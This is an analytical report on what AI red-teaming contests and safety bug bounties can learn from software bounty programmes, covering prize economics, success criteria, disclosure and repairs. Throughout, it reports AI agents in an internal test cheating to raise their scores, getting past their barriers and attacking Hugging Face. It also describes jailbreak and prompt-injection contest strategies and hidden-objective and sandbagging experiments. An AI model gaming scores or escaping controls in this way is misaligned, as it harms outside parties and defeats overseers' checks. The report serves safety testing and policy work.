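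In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score. The difference between the accounts still matters for preventing a repeat, because removing the answers from the internet would not have stopped agents that were trying to understand the scorer. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI could redact their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

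Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the controls around them. A better barrier would have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have been prone to cheating, and they could have tampered with their scores without leaving the test.

The topics of OpenAI's 2025 contest included cheating for a score, sabotage and inappropriate use of tools, all of which occurred at Hugging Face eleven months later. Holistic AI's entry showed that agents can fail in ways that the underlying model does not, but an attacker caused those failures. Neither of the two known winners showed agents cheating or breaking out on their own initiative.

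Contestants also could not have recreated the conditions of the incident. The contest gave them a small model to run on their own computers. The incident required much stronger models, one of them unreleased, along with days of computing time and more than a thousand agents that could find each other. It still surprised one of the investigators, who calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

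METR now wants outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants them to answer, such as whether the agents deceived people and whether a particular round of training encouraged the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need the developer's records of the agents' actions and training, which public contests normally don't provide.

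### What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty can reach

OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems, the Safety Bug Bounty, accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. This is sensible because it spares reviewers from sorting through many one-off results. Applied to unprompted misbehaviour, however, the same rule would exclude nearly everything worth worrying about. An agent that attacked a stranger's computer in one run out of a thousand would be far too dangerous to release, but a tester who caught it would not meet the threshold, which is 500 times higher.

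No public bounty of this kind could have caught the Hugging Face attack in advance. It happened during an internal OpenAI test with some of the usual protections switched off, and one of the models involved was not yet available to the public. Only OpenAI's staff could have seen the agents' message board before the attack.

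## Which lessons from engineering carry over to frontier models?

Most of what engineers have learned about running contests also applies to contests to attack frontier models. Their usual ways of interpreting the results apply less well, because a successful attack on a model differs from a flaw in a program. Organisers have to redesign the contest to look for unprompted misbehaviour.

### What one finding costs

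Prize money per finding looks far lower for AI models than for ordinary software.

| Test | Prize money | What the organisers counted | Prize money per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force cloud platform, 2019 | $123,000 | 54 flaws | About $2,280 |
| Agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successful attacks | About $2.80 |
| Agent contest, published in 2026 | $40,000 | 8,648 successful attacks | About $4.60 |

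On these figures, an AI finding is roughly 500 to 800 times cheaper, but the Air Force paid for separate defects that could each be fixed and retested, while the agent contests counted every successful attempt. If the Air Force had counted logins, a single missing password check could have produced thousands of findings at a few dollars each.

A fair comparison would need the number of separate weaknesses behind the successful attacks, which nobody knows. For the second contest, though, Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to label the strategies in each submission, grouped more than 150,000 labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies. The $40,000 prize fund comes to about $40 per cluster or $1,480 per strategy. These figures depend mostly on how finely the researchers divided the attacks, and neither is the price of a weakness, since several strategies may exploit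 the same one.

The second contest would match the Air Force's price if its 8,648 successes came from about 18 weaknesses, and the first would match it if its successes came from about 75. Those numbers are not absurd, so the contests are not good evidence that weaknesses in AI models are cheaper to find.

### A clear success test

Anyone can check a solution to an RSA puzzle by multiplying two numbers. Results in AI agent contests are almost as easy to check when the forbidden act leaves a trace, such as a payment or a deleted file. In the second agent contest, a program checked what the agent had done in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and the other two relied entirely on an AI judge.

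Harmful answers are harder to judge. McGregor and colleagues recall that the judges of the OLMo contest sometimes couldn't call an answer harmful without knowing why the user wanted it. Laws and taboos also differ between countries. CSET notes that organisations concerned with national security may care mostly about society-wide harm, so two organisers could grade the same answer differently.

A test for unprompted misbehaviour needs repeated trials and a written statement of how the model should behave. The HACMS testers could call a broken geofence a failure because somebody had specified where the fence was. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a model violates its developers' intent until the developers have stated it. They describe each of the 200 reports they received as a scientific argument that needed a small peer review. The most common reason for rejection was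 that a report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

### A target that stays fixed

The numbers in the RSA puzzles never changed. Ordinary software does change, but an engineer can usually find the code a report concerns and check whether it is still there. AI developers replace whole models within months, and the filters, instructions and tools in a product built on a model can change separately.

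Even the organisers of a contest may not know exactly what they are testing. While processing reports in the OLMo contest, the judges discovered that the model's filter was set to be more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself. Many of the reports therefore reflected the choice of how to connect the filter to the model, as well as the model's behaviour.

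Reports from ordinary users have the same problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most of the systems ask specifically only for the model's name.

An organiser can freeze one version for the length of a contest, as Anthropic did for its public demo. The results no longer apply once the developer replaces that version, so the test needs repeating. The second agent contest has become a series, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection.

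Freezing the model helps less with unprompted misbehaviour, which can depend heavily on the model's surroundings, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Flaws that can be repaired one by one

The Air Force and its contractor fixed 11 of the 12 flaws in the maintenance database at once. A programmer can often add a missing check without disturbing the rest of a program, but a language model has no separate line of code for each behaviour. Its developer can train it further or add a filter, but either step may change many other answers, including harmless ones.

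In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore expects bounties for finding AI safety problems to be less successful than software bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty partly avoids this difficulty. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a flaw outside the listed categories may qualify if it has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rule saves reviewers time, but it favours the AI flaws that most resemble software bugs over flaws such as a tendency to deceive users, which probably wouldn't have a discrete fix.

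The warning that OLMo's developers added to its model card gave users useful information but left the model as it was.

### Access and realistic conditions

The HACMS testers had source code and administrator rights in one partition. Some testers of AI safeguards get comparable access. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. It also switched off selected protections so the institute could test the others separately.

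Participants in public contests usually get much less access. They can still find jailbreaks and prompt injections, because real attackers often have no more access than they do. Limited access hinders them more when they search for hidden tendencies. In an Anthropic experiment where teams looked for an objective planted in a model, the only team without access to the training data or the model's internals failed to find it.

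Contest conditions also differ from real use in ways that can make attacks easier or harder. Contestants in the second agent contest knew more than most attackers would, but had only one turn. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents, compared with 4.8% for other agents using text-based tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios could make agents look weaker than they are in practice, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

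Reflection says it is helping to pay for a newer three-week public bounty on agents set up as they are in real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic contest of its kind. That is a sponsor's description, but testing agents in realistic setups addresses a weakness of the earlier contests.

Realistic tests are harder to design for unprompted misbehaviour. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably not appear in a contest. Records of ordinary use are more likely to contain it.

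### Findings that people can publish safely

A working attack on an AI product is more dangerous to publish than one on a cipher that nobody uses yet, particularly if it also works on other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on one of Alibaba's Qwen models but not on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own model and on open-weight models, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes.

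This caution is reasonable, but it leaves other researchers unable to check how many of the successes share a cause.

Unprompted misbehaviour is usually safer to describe. A report that a model invents laws or cheats on tests, like a pilot's account of a misheard altitude, warns other people and gives an attacker little help. Exceptions include the details of a security hole that an agent has exploited.

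| Condition | Misuse | Unprompted misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear success test | Yes for agents' actions; partly for harmful answers | Only with repeated trials and a written standard |
| Fixed target | Only while the developer freezes a version | Rarely, because the surroundings matter too |
| Separate repairs | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Enough access | Often for finding attacks; seldom for testing inner safeguards | Seldom in public contests |
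| Realistic conditions | Partly, and improving | Rarely |
| Safe publication | Totals yes; working methods often no | Usually |

### The case for copying the bounties

Levermore's strongest argument is that outsiders bring different methods and don't depend on the developer for a salary. Bounties can also reveal talented testers and produce examples that persuade policymakers to take a risk seriously. He estimates that software bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. The contests on agents and on gpt-oss-20b paid about $85 per participant, so AI contests can draw participants at a broadly similar price.

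Levermore prefers a contest in which an independent body or a government sets a threshold for dangerous behaviour and pays up to $1 million to anyone who shows that a model crosses it. The organiser would define in advance what counts as success, and the developer would not be the judge. He thought in 2023 that a well-funded trial would cost up to $500,000.

An early attempt by OpenAI, the ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, was less encouraging. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models. One researcher told Levermore that no entry had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design, and would ask future entrants for a collection of examples of one specific problem.

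Longpre and colleagues argue that outside reporting could be even more useful for AI than for ordinary software, because one flaw may affect models from several developers. One report could therefore protect many products if the recipient passed it on, but they found little evidence that developers share reports this way. The forms they studied had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The researchers have built a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases.

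One paper says AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software. Its survey shows that a person who finds a flaw shared by multiple AI systems may have to fill in several different forms, often for no pay. The survey doesn't measure the gap with software, because it compares AI reporting systems only with one another.

They also consider legal protection for good-faith researchers essential. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to fund AI safety bounties and create this protection. McGregor and colleagues want it to cover independent testing even where a developer has no formal programme. This lesson should transfer easily, because legal threats discourage testers for the same reasons whether the target is a website or a model.

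*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses a different safe harbour, for companies. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, reported it promptly and corrected it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. Aviation's confidential reporting system relies on a similar bargain. This kind of safe harbour seems better suited than a prize to unprompted misbehaviour, because the developer's own staff are often the first who could notice it.

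### The case against

Weedon welcomes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge as progress but asks who decides what counts as evidence and whether the findings change anything. Without a public account of how OpenAI uses the findings, she argues, outsiders can't tell real safety work from "accountability theater". She also questions the preference for new flaws, since developers may not have dealt with the known ones.

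The challenge illustrates the problem of repair. Weedon points out that under the model's open licence, OpenAI gave up the ability to impose safeguards later or revoke access. The contest could help OpenAI improve its next model, but the company couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded.

Levermore also warns that a bounty with a secrecy rule could pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have published. He notes that OpenAI had not released the entries to its feedback contest. People searching for dangerous capabilities might also cause harm directly, so he recommends trials and an annual safety review instead of a permanent commitment to run bounties as models grow more powerful.

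Supporters can answer some of this. Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Levermore that capable criminals will probably find a dangerous behaviour anyway, so bounties improve the odds that someone honest finds it first. HackerOne sells bounty services, but the argument is reasonable for attacks that are easy to find. It is weaker for methods that only a few specialists could discover, because the contest may create knowledge that criminals would not otherwise have.

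Supporters can also point out that the agent contests were poor advertising for most of their sponsors. The second contest's paper names all 13 models, and contestants broke every one. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says comparing models in this way can help users choose between them. Critics can reply that a published ranking still advertises the top-ranked developer, and that developers have kept the results of their biology bounties private.

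Both replies are partly right. A sponsor that wants good publicity can still run an informative test, as long as it has to decide whether to publish the results before seeing them. Levermore's independent organiser would help with this, but would still need the developer's cooperation to test anything beyond the public product.

### Do repairs stop new attacks?

A good test would be to have new attackers try two versions of a model, one trained on the attacks from an earlier contest and one without that training. Neither agent contest included this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

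The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is encouraging, but it was measured on attacks collected before Gemini 3 Pro entered the comparison. Google may have changed many things between the two models, and people trying to break the newer one might have found other attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested published defences that had looked excellent against older attacks, and these mostly failed against attacks designed to break them.

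Some strategies also last a long time. The most successful strategy in the second agent contest was already on the list of common strategies in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the first contest. Several developers had sponsored the first contest. They may have made the strategy much less reliable since then, but they had clearly not closed off that whole class of attack.

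A single template can also produce many findings. In the first contest, one attack template worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Gemini model, with only the harmful request changed. Fixing the underlying weakness could have stopped successes in more than half the scenarios, while blocking the exact wording would have prevented very little.

Anthropic's filters provide the best evidence that repairs can generalise. Anthropic identified two classes of attack that got past its earlier filters and designed the next generation with them in mind. Human testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new filters but no universal jailbreak, even though the filters refused fewer harmless requests than before. Because these testers could try new attacks, the result is more informative than a replay of old ones. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and no comparison group attacked the old filters at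 the same time. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* accepts that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Developers can reuse contest attacks as automatic tests, and OpenAI says it does this with its red-teaming results. These tests show whether an old weakness has returned. A model that passes may have learned to resist the whole class of attack, or only the examples in the test. To make it less likely that models would learn only the examples, the organisers of the first agent contest planned to keep a private leaderboard and update it with attacks from later contests.

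A developer could separate the two explanations by withholding some attacks from training. Suppose a model fails on 40% of the attacks in a collection before training, and afterwards fails on 2% of those it trained on, 5% of close variations and 35% of attacks that use other strategies. The developer has made the model much better at resisting the attacks it trained on and close variations of them, but has done little about the rest of the collection. New human attackers would then show whether the collection had missed anything important.

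Repairs outside the model may generalise better. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted material from controlling their actions. If an agent has no means of sending money, a new form of prompt injection can't make it send any. The HACMS engineers relied on the same principle when they let the testers take over the camera software but kept that software isolated from the flight controls. Such limits also make agents less useful, because an agent that can't send money can't pay its user's bills. And they can fail, as the barriers around OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

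### Designing a more informative contest

DARPA reported that automated systems had found 86% of the flaws it planted in software, which helped people judge how much confidence to place in those systems when they found nothing. The organiser of a jailbreak contest could do something similar by secretly sending some contestants to a version of the filters with a known weakness. If most of them missed it, an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that the filters were secure.

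In a contest to find unprompted misbehaviour, an organiser could train hidden tendencies into some copies of a model, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask contestants which are which. The ordinary copies would show how often contestants raise false alarms, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. The experiments with a hidden objective and with deliberate underperformance suggest that contestants' success would vary greatly with the tendency and with their access to the model. The organiser would therefore need to plant several kinds of tendency, and a good score would still be only weak evidence that contestants could detect other kinds.

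AI contests have an advantage over most engineering contests because a model running on the organiser's servers can leave a complete record of attempts. The OLMo contest recorded every prompt and answer, so contestants could not hide the cases in which the model behaved well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. OpenAI could not have collected the same record for gpt-oss-20b, because contestants could run it on their own computers.

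The log should include working hours and computing budgets as well as the number of attempts, because ten thousand automated variations of one attack may involve less searching than ten different ideas from a specialist.

**Published rules and null results.** Levermore recommends announcing a disclosure policy in advance, publishing safe entries by default and explaining publicly why any others must stay secret. An organiser could also promise to publish the total testers, hours, claims and payments by a fixed date, whatever the outcome. These totals would be more useful if the developer also reported what it changed, as Weedon wants.

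**Rewards for distinct causes.** During the OLMo contest, the organisers offered $50 for a single interesting failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. Contestants mass-produced jailbreaks for the smaller reward, and at the end of the first day the organisers stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks. The change annoyed one security engineer, who went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for more systematic work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the earlier small payments. They therefore recommend keeping a modest reward for single examples but capping how much people can earn from it.

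OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 also rewarded breadth, since a single prompt had to get the model to answer all ten questions. But two broad jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness, so breadth does not establish novelty. In the agent contests, researchers grouped attacks by how similar their text was, using a stricter threshold in the first contest than in the second. A looser threshold merges more attacks into each group, so the choice of threshold affects how many discoveries there seem to be.

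A trial repair would be a better guide to whether two attacks share a cause. If one change to the model or its filters stops both without blocking harmless requests, the organiser has good reason to pay a single reward for them. If it stops only the first, the second deserves its own reward. This approach would delay some payments, and a very broad filter could make unrelated attacks look alike. The approach would also give the organiser a strong reason to attempt the repair before announcing how many flaws the contest had found.
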